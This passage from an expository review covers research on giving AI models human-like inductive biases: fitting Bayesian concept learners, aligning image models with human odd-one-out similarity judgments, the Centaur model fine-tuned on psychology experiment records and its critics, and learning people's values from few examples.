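Refitting the prior hardly helped, even with a separate adjustable probability for each of 5,084 hypotheses. People seem to depart from the Bayesian model in other ways. After seeing 8, 80 and 48, for example, their judgments partly followed the rule "ends in 8", which 80 contradicts. The original model rules that hypothesis out, whatever the prior. Ellis's system is more flexible because it can propose rules outside a fixed list and allows occasional exceptions. Still, a prior fitted to people may capture only part of their inductive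 bias.

On 11 logical concepts absent from fine-tuning, the fine-tuned transformer still predicted people better than the version with only Bayesian training, in all five training runs. In another case study, Lake and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on one category-learning experiment, and it predicted participants in a second experiment almost as well as a transformer fine-tuned on the second experiment itself. Using Lake and Baroni's invented words, they also found that fine-tuning on human answers could replace the hand-written mistakes in the original training targets.

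The order in which people see examples can matter too. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) extended Ellis's method to examples that arrive one at a time. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on the hypothesis "numbers around 30" and keep it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on "multiples of three" and disregard the 31. An ideal Bayesian learner that considered every hypothesis would reach the same conclusion in either order.

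The extended system reproduces the effect because it keeps a limited number of hypotheses and revises them as it goes. Reducing the limit from 70 hypotheses to 20 reproduced the behaviour of people who had to remember other numbers during the task. In Zendo, a game in which players test a hidden rule by building arrangements of shapes, the system fitted people's behaviour better than a model designed for the game, but the fit eventually worsened as computation increased. The system's prior favoured short descriptions and was not fitted to people. Some human-like generalization therefore seems to come from a limited search for hypotheses, which an accurate prior alone would not provide.

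Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot learn concepts its language model does not already understand, and that it probably does not describe quick judgments that people cannot put into words. Ellis likewise left out concepts such as "dog", which depend on perception. Because people recognize dogs easily but cannot state a rule for them, their similarity judgments may be a better source of bias for such concepts than their descriptions.

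## Reshaping image models with human similarity judgments

People can usually pick the odd one out of three photographs, even when they can't define the categories involved. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used these choices to test whether better image classifiers also group things more as people do. Larger models classified photographs more accurately, but their similarity judgments did not consistently match people's more closely. Across all the models, the correlation between classification accuracy and agreement with people was 0.099. Because scale alone did not produce human-like similarity judgments, researchers have tried to instill them through further training.

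### The odd-one-out task

The photographs came from THINGS, a collection that covers 1,854 kinds of object. Participants saw three objects and chose the one that differed most from the other two. The candelabra is the obvious choice when shown with a cat and a dog, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra. Since people often disagree, no model can predict every choice. The psychologists collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and calculated that the best possible model would match about 67 percent of individual choices, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

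A neural network can take the same test. It converts each image into a list of numbers, its representation, and researchers calculate how similar each pair of lists is. The two most similar images form a pair, which leaves the third as the odd one out. The similarities, S, can also be turned into probabilities. For images i, j and k,

$$P(k \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

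If the cat and the dog have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to the candelabra, the probability that the candelabra is the odd one out is e²/(e² + 2), or about 79 percent. Representational alignment is the degree to which a model's similarities match people's similarity judgments. One measure of it is the share of triplets on which a network picks the same odd one out as people do.

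In the 2022 study, networks' scores varied considerably with the training objective but little with the architecture, even though some architectures classified images much better than others. Models trained on images paired with text, or on larger and more varied collections, agreed more with people. At least among these engineered designs, the bias depended mainly on the data and the objective.

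Later work has mostly confirmed that more accurate models are not necessarily more humanlike. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on how they group images. Of these, 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 matched people's errors as closely as people matched one another's. Which models were most humanlike also depended on the task. DINOv2 came closest to people on colour similarity but was average on similarity of meaning, where CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, did best.

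*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that a network trained to sort images into just eight broad classes, far fewer than usual, matched human similarity judgments better than every pretrained model in the paper's comparison. The classes came from CLIP's representations.

### From human choices to ten million triplets

The 2022 study also found that fitting a simple transformation of a network's representations to some of the THINGS choices improved agreement with people on new images and in two other experiments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues developed this into a training method, AligNet, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). The November 2025 *Nature* version gives the same accuracy figures on THINGS.

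THINGS now has 4.7 million human choices, but they cover only one image of each object. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two models directly on these choices, the models overfitted and in almost all cases became worse at classifying other images from one example per class. AligNet instead uses the human choices to adjust a teacher model, which then labels a much larger set of images. It has three stages.

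The first stage fits the teacher, an image-and-text model called SigLIP, to people's choices. The teacher's own weights stay fixed, and a matrix W and a vector b transform each representation x into Wx + b. The fitting minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_s^* \,\|\, q_s) + \lambda\,\lVert W - \bar{w} I\rVert^2$$

For each triplet s, p* contains the probabilities that people would choose each image, and q contains the teacher's probabilities. The first term measures how far apart p* and q are. Since a single answer doesn't show how unsure a person was, a Bayesian model estimates p* from the pattern of choices across the dataset.

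The second term, weighted by λ, preserves the teacher's local structure, such as which breeds of dog look alike. It does this by keeping W close to w̄I, where w̄ is the mean of W's diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. If W equalled w̄I, it would scale all distances equally, so every image would keep the same neighbours. Fitting raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 percent.

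In the second stage, the adjusted teacher labels ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million training photographs. An algorithm groups the teacher's representations into clusters and draws ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gives a student network three probabilities instead of a single answer. A label of 90, 5 and 5 percent indicates an easy choice, while 40, 35 and 25 percent indicates that people would disagree.

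The third stage fine-tunes student networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights. The students are all vision transformers. Some were first trained to classify labelled images, some to write captions or match images with text, and others on images without labels.

### Agreement at three levels

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new choices from 473 people. Coarse triplets contain three different categories, fine triplets contain three images from one category, and boundary triplets contain two images from one category and one from another. The table shows the percentage of triplets on which two of the students matched the majority of people. The classifier had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs and DINOv2 from unlabelled images. As a control, the researchers also trained students on labels from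 a teacher that they had not fitted to human choices.

| Triplets | Student | Original | Unaligned teacher | Aligned teacher | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Classifier | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| Coarse | DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | Classifier | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| Fine | DINOv2 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 65.9 |
| Boundary | Classifier | 88.7 | 91.7 | 94.0 | 89.2 |
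| Boundary | DINOv2 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.2 |

The largest gains were on coarse triplets. Before alignment, the classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed lizards near other animals. The gains on fine triplets were smaller, and one student, DINOv1, did not improve on them.

Some student models scored higher than the level of agreement among people, but this doesn't mean they are more humanlike than a person. The human figure compares one participant's choice with the majority choice of the others. Because individual choices are noisy, a model that captures the average opinion can predict the majority better than a typical participant does.

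The unaligned teacher accounts for nearly two thirds of the classifier's gain on coarse triplets, so much of that improvement came from copying a stronger model. For DINOv2, however, the unaligned teacher reduced agreement at every level, while the aligned teacher raised it. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared two versions of the classifier, one trained with each teacher, and chose the 200 pairs of images on which they disagreed most. They then asked 49 people to rate how similar the images in each pair were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned version's similarities and at −0.12 with the unaligned version's. This is good evidence that the human choices changed which images the student models represented as similar.

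After alignment, the students' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to between about 0.4 and 0.5.

### What human judgments add to generalization

Muttenthaler and colleagues next tested whether the aligned students could classify images after seeing one labelled example per class. They froze each student and trained a simple classifier on its representations. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of student and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose by a factor of 2.7.

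The students also improved on some tests where the images themselves were out-of-distribution. All the students improved on a set of tests in which a classifier might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. But the SigLIP students became slightly worse on blurred or noisy images and on drawings and sculptures. The newer SigLIP2 gained little or nothing on the out-of-distribution versions of ImageNet, and sometimes got worse.

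Human judgments explain only a small part of the one-example gains. In the control, students of the unaligned teacher improved almost as much as students of the aligned one, and Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the teacher model and the distillation method. The aligned teacher's remaining advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Students did substantially worse when the three images in each triplet were chosen at random.

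Human judgments may have contributed more on the tests with new breeds and other subtypes. The teacher model itself improved when Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned it on triplets labelled by its adjusted version. It had no stronger model to copy, so they suggest that the human part of the labels was responsible. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with the unaligned teacher, because the extra training or the choice of triplets could also have helped.

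### Meta-learning without human judgments

Practice on the right tasks might also reshape a model's representations, without human judgments. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*. They suggest that people's representations are organized as they are because people constantly have to learn new distinctions from a few examples. For example, a painter may care about an apple's colour, while someone hungry may care that it is a fruit.

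The training used no human similarity judgments or other human responses. Demircan and colleagues created the tasks with a sparse autoencoder, a network that broke CLIP's internal activity into many features. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as fabric items or small animals. Each of the 7,251 training tasks used one feature. In each episode, a small transformer saw 120 images in sequence, about half of which had the feature. It predicted whether each image had the feature and how strongly, then received the correct answer before predicting the next.

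The images passed through one of four frozen image encoders and then a linear layer before reaching the transformer. The outer loop trained the linear layer along with the transformer. After training, Demircan and colleagues discarded the transformer and kept the linear layer. This layer applies a fixed linear transformation to the encoder's representations, much like the one AligNet's teacher uses, but it was not fitted to human choices.

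They compared the new representations with the original ones on THINGS, on Muttenthaler and colleagues' three kinds of triplet, and on two learning tasks. In the category task, 91 people learned a hidden rule, such as whether an object belongs in a kitchen, by guessing and getting feedback. In the reward task, 82 people learned which of two objects would earn them more. The table gives the probability that the meta-learned version models the group's choices better than the original, where 0.5 means no evidence either way.

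| Test | SigLIP2 | MAE | DINOv3 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |
| Fine triplets | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Coarse and boundary triplets | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |
| Category learning | 0.94 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |
| Reward learning | 0.55 | ≥ 0.99 | ≥ 0.99 | 0.51 |

These probabilities don't measure the size of an improvement, since even a tiny one can produce a value close to 1 if it recurs in nearly every participant. Demircan and colleagues measure size by how much better than chance a model predicts people's choices, but they show these results only in graphs. In scans of three people, the meta-learned representations also predicted activity in higher visual areas of the brain better than the originals did.

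In the most informative control, a network was trained on the same tasks without episodes. It had a separate output for each task, so it didn't need to infer which task it was doing. The meta-learned representations predicted human behavior better than the control's in most comparisons, which suggests that practice at learning mattered as well as exposure to the concepts. But on reward learning, only the meta-learned DINOv3 clearly outperformed both its original version and this control.

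Tasks based on textures and object parts were less effective than tasks based on high-level concepts, but there were also fewer of them, only 499, which may explain part of the difference. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM had little effect in most cases.

Human concepts may still have influenced the training indirectly. CLIP learned from images paired with text, much of it presumably written by people, and Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are limited to the concepts CLIP can represent. The study shows that training can make representations more human-like without direct human judgments, but not that tasks from a source unrelated to human language would do the same.

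### Similarity in context

Both methods give each image one fixed position, so the similarity of two images never changes, whereas people's judgments of similarity change with context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, using pictures of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. The cart picture resembles the dog picture because both contain an animal, and it resembles the canoe picture because both show vehicles. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog as the odd one out, but people picked the canoe when given a picture of a deer as context.

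Their model calculates the similarity of images i and j in context c as

$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

where x̃ is an image's transformed representation and A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the context image. The matrix changes how much each feature counts. Suppose there are only two features, "animal" and "vehicle", so that the dog is (1, 0), the cart (1, 1) and the canoe (0, 1). With equal weights, the cart is equally similar to both. If the deer raises the weight of "animal" to 2 and lowers that of "vehicle" to 0.5, the cart has a similarity of 2 to the dog and 0.5 to the canoe, and the canoe becomes the odd one out.

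Born and colleagues tested three image models in their original and AligNet versions. The AligNet version of DINOv2 matched 57.7 percent of human choices without changes, 59.8 percent after they fitted a new fixed transformation to the task, and 68.7 percent with context. Context added about 9 points to each of the three aligned models and between 7 and 10 points to the originals, so aligning the models to one fixed set of similarities did not make up for the lack of context.

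The way Born and colleagues built the dataset may exaggerate this benefit. The original participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two that most resembled it. The researchers turned each answer into triplets, with the central picture as the context, the two chosen pictures as the pair and an unchosen one as the odd one out. A model could therefore do well by finding the picture least like the context, without changing how it compared the other pictures with one another. The researchers acknowledge that people never judged whether the two chosen pictures resembled each other.

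### Agreeing on what is alike and on how to generalize

Two learners can make the same similarity judgments and still generalize differently. Suppose both think a dog is more like a wolf than like a canoe, and then learn that a certain dog carries a disease. One may expect the disease only in other dogs, and the other in all mammals. Odd-one-out choices would not distinguish these learners, because such choices show which things are more alike but not how far to extend a conclusion. Similarity judgments about morally relevant actions would have the same problem, since people can agree that two actions are alike without agreeing on whether either is wrong.

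Two experiments show this separation. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained one student from random weights using only AligNet triplets. It matched human choices on THINGS almost as well as the pretrained students, but with one labelled example per ImageNet class, it classified only about 27 percent of images correctly, compared with 56 percent for a SigLIP model of the same size. In Demircan and colleagues' study, meta-learning made SigLIP2 and CLIP better at predicting which objects people find alike, but did not clearly improve their predictions of how people learn about rewards.

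Like scores in the tile game, accuracy on new images does not show that a model generalizes as people do. Demircan and colleagues' learning tasks come closer to showing this because they compare models with people's actual choices, including their mistakes. But the image models supplied only the representations. A standard statistical method did the learning and was refitted as each participant received feedback. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the representations suit human-like learning than that the image models learn like people.

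## Fine-tuning language models on records of human choices

Psychologists have spent decades recording the choices people make in experiments on gambling, memory, planning and category learning. These records show how people use what they have learned, whereas similarity judgments show only which things people find alike. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large language model on such records to produce Centaur, which predicts people's choices better than almost all the specialized models they compared it with. Critics dispute whether Centaur behaves like a person when it acts by itself, and whether good predictions reveal anything about the mind.

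### Experiments written out in words

Binz and colleagues built a collection called Psych-101 from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, with the instructions first and then every trial in order. In one experiment, the text describes a tree's leafiness and branchiness, then gives the key the participant pressed and the points it earned.

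The base model was Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left its weights fixed and added a small adapter to each layer. If X is the layer's input and W is its original weight matrix, the new output is

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, L₂ expands these to the size of the output, and α scales the adapter's output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million original weights, but its adapter has 16,000. In total, the adapters added 0.15 percent to the model's parameters.

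The loss covered only the text recording human responses, so the model learned to predict what people did and not how experimenters write. For each prediction, it could use the instructions, the descriptions of what participants saw, the feedback and the participant's earlier choices. Training took one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting.

### New people and new experiments

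Binz and colleagues held out 10 percent of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the choices people made. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 64 percent.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialized cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
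| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On familiar experiments, the specialized models gave people's choices a typical probability of 57 percent, and Centaur did better in all but one experiment. However, Binz and colleagues fitted each specialized model to all participants with a single set of parameters. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts such models at a disadvantage, since psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately. Centaur, by contrast, could pick up a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the text.

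In the other three tests, the whole experiment was out-of-distribution with respect to Psych-101. One test gave a planning task a new cover story, replacing the spaceships used to search for treasure in Psych-101 with magic carpets. Another used a new task structure, in which people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards. This was a fairly small change, since Psych-101 has similar tasks with two options and with more than three.

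The specialized model also scored poorly on the three-option task partly because its parameters came from a two-option task. Its score of 0.98 is not much better than the score of about 1.10 from guessing evenly among three options. The result shows that those parameters transferred badly, but a model fitted to the new task might have done much better.

Logical reasoning was the hardest test, because Binz and colleagues deliberately left all such studies out of Psych-101. Fine-tuning still helped, but Centaur typically assigned a probability of only 19 percent to the answers people gave. Centaur also predicted behaviour in six further experiments, including one on moral decisions, more consistently than smaller models or models without fine-tuning.

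A smaller version of Centaur, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, did nearly as well on tasks close to its training data but generalized less robustly to new experiments. This suggests that Centaur's ability to generalize depends heavily on what the larger Llama model learned before fine-tuning. Llama's original training text may also have included descriptions of similar experiments, in which case the new domains were absent only from the fine-tuning data.

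### Predicting choices and making them

A model can predict a person well without being able to behave like one. Suppose someone chooses option A 50 times and then, when A stops being rewarded, switches to B for the next 50 trials. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if the model plays the game itself and starts with A, it never switches to B.

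Binz and colleagues recognized this problem and ran what they called a much stronger test, letting Centaur respond to its own earlier choices in three experiments. In one, the horizon task, people choose between two options with uncertain rewards. Experimenters dictate the first four choices, and participants then get either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar option makes more sense with six, because participants have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points per choice and people earned 52.78, a difference within the three-point margin that Binz and colleagues had set for treating the two as equivalent. Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

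Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and reached a less favourable conclusion. They measured how often Centaur chose the better option, and found neither the difference that people show between the short and long versions nor the improvement that people make over the six free choices. The two groups used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict, since a player can earn a human-like average while exploring at the wrong times.

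Their other results are also unfavourable to Centaur. In a task where the better of two options became the worse one after 50 trials, some runs of Centaur never switched. Llama without fine-tuning adapted more normally, although it was worse at predicting choices. They compared the models with a simulated learner rather than human records, but people are known to switch within several trials of such a change. In a card-sorting test not included in Psych-101, Centaur kept following outdated rules, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do.

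These failures matter both for explaining people and for building machines that generalize like them. When a machine acts in the world, its actions affect the situations it faces later, so small departures from human behaviour can lead it into situations that no human record covers.

Simulated choices can be useful to researchers. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that data from models like Centaur is often hard to distinguish from human data, but that researchers must keep checking any simulator against new human results. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Centaur simulated 25 participants in each of 50 experiments, and the paper reports that theories developed from such data can generalize to people.

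### Altered and missing instructions

Researchers can also test what Centaur learned by removing information that a person would need. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the description of the task from the history of choices. Centaur outperformed specialized models even when they gave it no task, but underperformed in other tests when they removed the history. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

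Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They changed the input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur again beat the specialized models on all four, which it could not have done by obeying.
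- They removed everything except the participant's choices. Centaur still beat the specialized models on two of the four.

Centaur did significantly better with the original instructions than in any of these conditions, so it did use the rest of the text. But Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

The instruction to answer J is weaker evidence than it appears, because the text that followed it still described a real participant, who sometimes pressed other keys. A system meant to predict that participant should disregard an instruction the participant was plainly not following. Removing the instructions has a similar weakness, since a description of trees, keys and points reveals a lot about the task.

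The condition with only the choices is more informative, because nobody could work out the task from a list of key presses. Part of Centaur's success there may still be legitimate, since a person's earlier choices carry information about that person. But its success also shows that a model can beat a specialized one without understanding the task, so the scores in the table above cannot establish that Centaur understands it.

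A better test would give people and Centaur the same altered instructions and compare their responses. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed slightly or the instructions are absurd. This objection applies most directly to generalization, because a model that follows patterns in the data and one that follows the task can make the same predictions in familiar experiments but different ones when the task changes. Liu and Ding add that their results invalidate only the assumption that ordinary test items are enough to check the general approach, not the approach itself.

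### Whether prediction explains minds

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call this a category error. They argue that a theory of cognition must propose mechanisms, such as how memories form and fade, and that Centaur proposes none. They also argue that a good theory rules out some possible findings. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but the method behind Centaur could fit such data as easily as real data.

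Centaur was much worse at predicting an artificial player of economic games (35 percent correct) than at predicting people (64 percent). This shows that the trained model is biased towards human behaviour, but it doesn't refute Orr and colleagues' argument, because the bias came from the training data and the same method could have produced a different bias with different data.

Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a full reply to their critics, but their original paper contains a partial answer. They treat turning Centaur into a theory as the next step, and give an example of how its predictions might help. People in an earlier experiment chose between two products, each with four expert ratings. The researchers used a language model to generate the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break ties. They turned this into a simple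 model, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the simple model did not. In these cases, people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A revised model that blends the two strategies is understandable to a reader and fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur.

So Centaur helped researchers find an explanation, but it is not itself an explanation. Orr and colleagues' main objection is about explaining minds, and a machine could generalize as people do without answering it. Another of their points also applies to generalization. In one Psych-101 experiment, 463 people had to respond to some signals and withhold a response to others. They saw the signals in real time, whereas Centaur reads a transcript. Nobody has given people the transcript version, so it is unclear how far people and Centaur are doing the same task.

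In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it the ascription fallacy to infer shared mechanisms from matching outputs. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but an explanation of how one flies doesn't carry over to the other. Centaur is trained to match human responses, so we should expect it to match them whether or not its internal processes resemble human ones.

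They support this with the planning task from the cover-story test. In some comparisons, other language models that had no special training on the task but could look up a description of its structure fitted human choices about as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues had found that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of brain scans, but Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without such fine-tuning can also agree closely with brain activity. Both results weaken the evidence that Centaur works like a brain, though neither shows that it works differently.

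This objection is mainly about explaining minds, but it bears indirectly on generalization, because two systems with different mechanisms can agree on every tested case and disagree on the next one. The repeat-the-last-choice model, for example, matches a person until it has to make choices without the person's earlier ones to copy. A shared mechanism is one reason to expect agreement in new cases, but success on broad and demanding tests can be another, even if the mechanism remains unknown.

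In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), the same group argues that Centaur is not domain-general. They imagine a demon that can compare any two tasks perfectly, including the procedure the agent uses to carry them out. Gambling and card sorting are different tasks for a person, but Centaur always receives a text about someone in an experiment and produces the next piece of it. The demon would therefore judge the two tasks to be identical in each of the 12,720 possible pairs of the 160 experiments. The group concludes that Centaur does only one task and so cannot be domain-general.

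The argument depends on counting the agent's procedure as part of the task. By that standard, no system that only continues text could be domain-general, however well it predicted people in new situations. The objection therefore bears on whether Centaur is a theory of the mind, but has little bearing on whether it generalizes as a mind does. It still matters for any machine meant to share human values, because Centaur can correctly predict what happens next in a story about a participant without having anything like the participant's reasons.

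### Starting from a Bayesian model

Centaur's biases come from an enormous body of text as well as from human choices, which makes it hard to tell why it succeeds. Bayesian distillation with Behavioral Tuning (BBT), which Lake and colleagues applied to the Number Game, gives researchers more control. They distil a Bayesian model into a small transformer, fine-tune the transformer on human responses and keep the version that best predicts a separate set of responses. Fine-tuning can change the network's prior, how it uses evidence, or anything else in its behaviour.

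A BBT network's input also differs from Centaur's. With one partial exception, it includes the correct answers to earlier items instead of the participant's own responses, so the network cannot use people's tendency to repeat themselves to predict their responses.

Lake and colleagues used the same design, with about 30 million parameters, for the Number Game and three other kinds of concept learning. The table gives the log-likelihood of held-out human responses, where values closer to zero are better.

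| Model | Numbers | Logical concepts | Simple categories | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | −31,332.6 | −79,023.3 | −5,554.4 | not tested |
| Network, Bayesian training only | −31,435.7 | −77,249.9 | −5,601.1 | −466.4 |
| Network, human data only | −31,465.2 | −106,926.3 | −5,924.7 | −1,653.6 |
| Network, both (BBT) | −28,157.9 | −69,423.8 | −5,260.8 | −343.6 |

The combination performed best in all four cases, and human data alone performed worst, so these networks needed a suitable bias before they could learn much from a limited record of behaviour.

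The logical concepts came from the large experiment that Ellis also used. Fine-tuning shifted the network toward simpler rules. When the real rule concerned the largest blue object, for example, both people and the network tended to accept other blue objects. The best earlier Bayesian model had treated about half of the object labels as random noise. Lake and colleagues included no noise in their starting model and let fine-tuning account for the exceptions, which suggests that some of this apparent noise was predictable.

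The simple categories were four of Shepard's six types of concept. The human data came from 48 adults aged 18 to 21 and 48 aged 60 to 87, who had to remember earlier examples because they did not stay on the screen. During fine-tuning, the network also learned a set of numbers for each age group. Its simulated accuracy was then 86.9 percent for younger adults and 77.7 percent for older ones, compared with 78.6 and 65.9 percent for the real participants. The network therefore reproduced the older group's lower accuracy but made fewer mistakes than the people in either group.

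In the fourth case, Lake and colleagues reused Lake and Baroni's invented words but left out the hand-written mistakes. The Bayesian training contained only the rules and a little random noise, so the network could learn the biases only from the responses of 166 new participants to eight other sets of rules. It then had to predict people's answers on Lake and Baroni's original set.

| Share of errors | People | Bayesian training only | BBT |
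|---|---|---|---|
| One circle per word | 24.4% | 10.4% | 44.4% |
| Order of words kept (errors involving kiki) | 23.3% | 0% | 7.0% |

The network picked up both biases from human behaviour and applied them to rules it had not seen in fine-tuning, but it showed the first too strongly and the second too weakly. Its overall score of −343.6 was slightly better than the −349.2 of Lake and Baroni's best network. That network was about one twentieth of the size, so the small difference is weak evidence about which way of adding the biases is better.

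Lake and colleagues ask where the biases in their models come from. Some of the network's biases come from the Bayesian model and the rest from adults' responses. That doesn't explain how people acquired them, and Lake and colleagues stress that their two training stages are not a theory of child development. As a starting point for such a theory, they suggest distilling plausible innate knowledge into a network and then training it on video from cameras worn by children. If the network developed adult biases without being trained on adults' responses, that would be evidence about where the biases come from. They also propose distilling competing Bayesian models into networks and fine-tuning them all on the same data, to see which assumptions best explain human behaviour.

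### What a record of choices contains

Centaur and BBT both learn from what people did, including their mistakes. When a participant forgets a rule and presses the wrong key, the training target is the wrong key. This is correct for predicting people, because a model that left out the older adults' lower accuracy would predict them worse. But an older person who wanted help with sorting would presumably want the right answer, not an imitation of their own errors.

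Critics have also faulted Centaur for lacking human limits, saying that it recalls too many digits and responds faster than any person could (Science, 2025). These are serious defects in a model of the mind, but a better memory would not be a defect in a machine that acts on people's behalf, as long as the machine still has the right values.

Records of human choices do not show which choices were mistakes and which reflected preferences. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee in 90 of 100 trials. They might always want tea but press a key at random in a fifth of the trials, which would give 80 deliberate choices of tea and about 10 accidental ones. Or they might pay attention throughout and want coffee one time in ten. A model that predicts tea with 90 percent probability is equally accurate in both cases, but a machine that fetches the drinks should bring tea every time in the first case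 and sometimes coffee in the second. Telling the cases apart requires evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as whether the person sends the coffee back.

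## Learning a person's values and preferences from few examples

A machine that acts for someone usually has to infer what that person wants from a few reactions, and it can do harm while it is still learning. Two experiments test what might help. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, 2023) varied which actions an artificial agent treated as alike and measured how well it learned people's moral judgments. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned language models to imitate an ideal Bayesian learner of a user's preferences.

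### From similar actions to similar judgments

Wynn and colleagues imagine a robot assistant whose owner penalizes it for stealing candy. The robot should conclude that it must not steal candy or do other things the owner would consider harmful. Whether it generalizes this way depends on which actions it treats as similar.

Their agents have a fixed table of similarities between every pair of actions, known as a kernel. They learn only how rewards vary across this table. To predict the reward for a new action, such an agent can use

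$$\hat{y} = k_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

Here y contains the rewards for the actions it has tried, K the similarities among those actions, and k_* their similarities to the new action.

Suppose an agent has tried two actions from the experiment. "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" brought a reward of −40, and paying for a cup of coffee brought +30. If each action has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other, the agent can predict a new action's reward by multiplying each known reward by that action's similarity to the new one and adding the results. Suppose the new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. An agent that gives this a similarity of 0.7 to stealing and 0.1 to buying coffee predicts −28 + 3 = −25. An agent that groups actions by whether they mention paying might use 0.2 and 0.6 instead. It would predict −8 + 18 = +10 and might refuse to pay.

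Wynn and colleagues analysed what happens when a student's similarities differ from a teacher's. In a simple case, two tried actions with rewards y₁ and y₂ have similarity c to each other, and each has similarity g to a new action. The predicted reward for the new action is g(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + c). If the two rewards add up to −60 and the teacher's values are g = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the teacher's prediction is −25. A student whose g is too low by 0.2 predicts −15, while a student whose c is too high by 0.2 predicts about −21. In theory, then, errors grow as representational alignment falls, and agreement on how new actions relate to familiar ones matters most.

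In this analysis, the teacher's similarities are the standard of correctness. The analysis shows that a student with human-like similarities would make the same predictions as a learner with human similarities, but only an experiment can show whether those predictions would match what people value.

### Simulated agents

Wynn and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. Each of 50 actions had a moral score between −3 and 3, and the similarity of two actions depended on how close their scores were. To reduce an agent's alignment, they replaced some of the scores with random ones and recalculated the similarities. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between the original and recalculated similarities.

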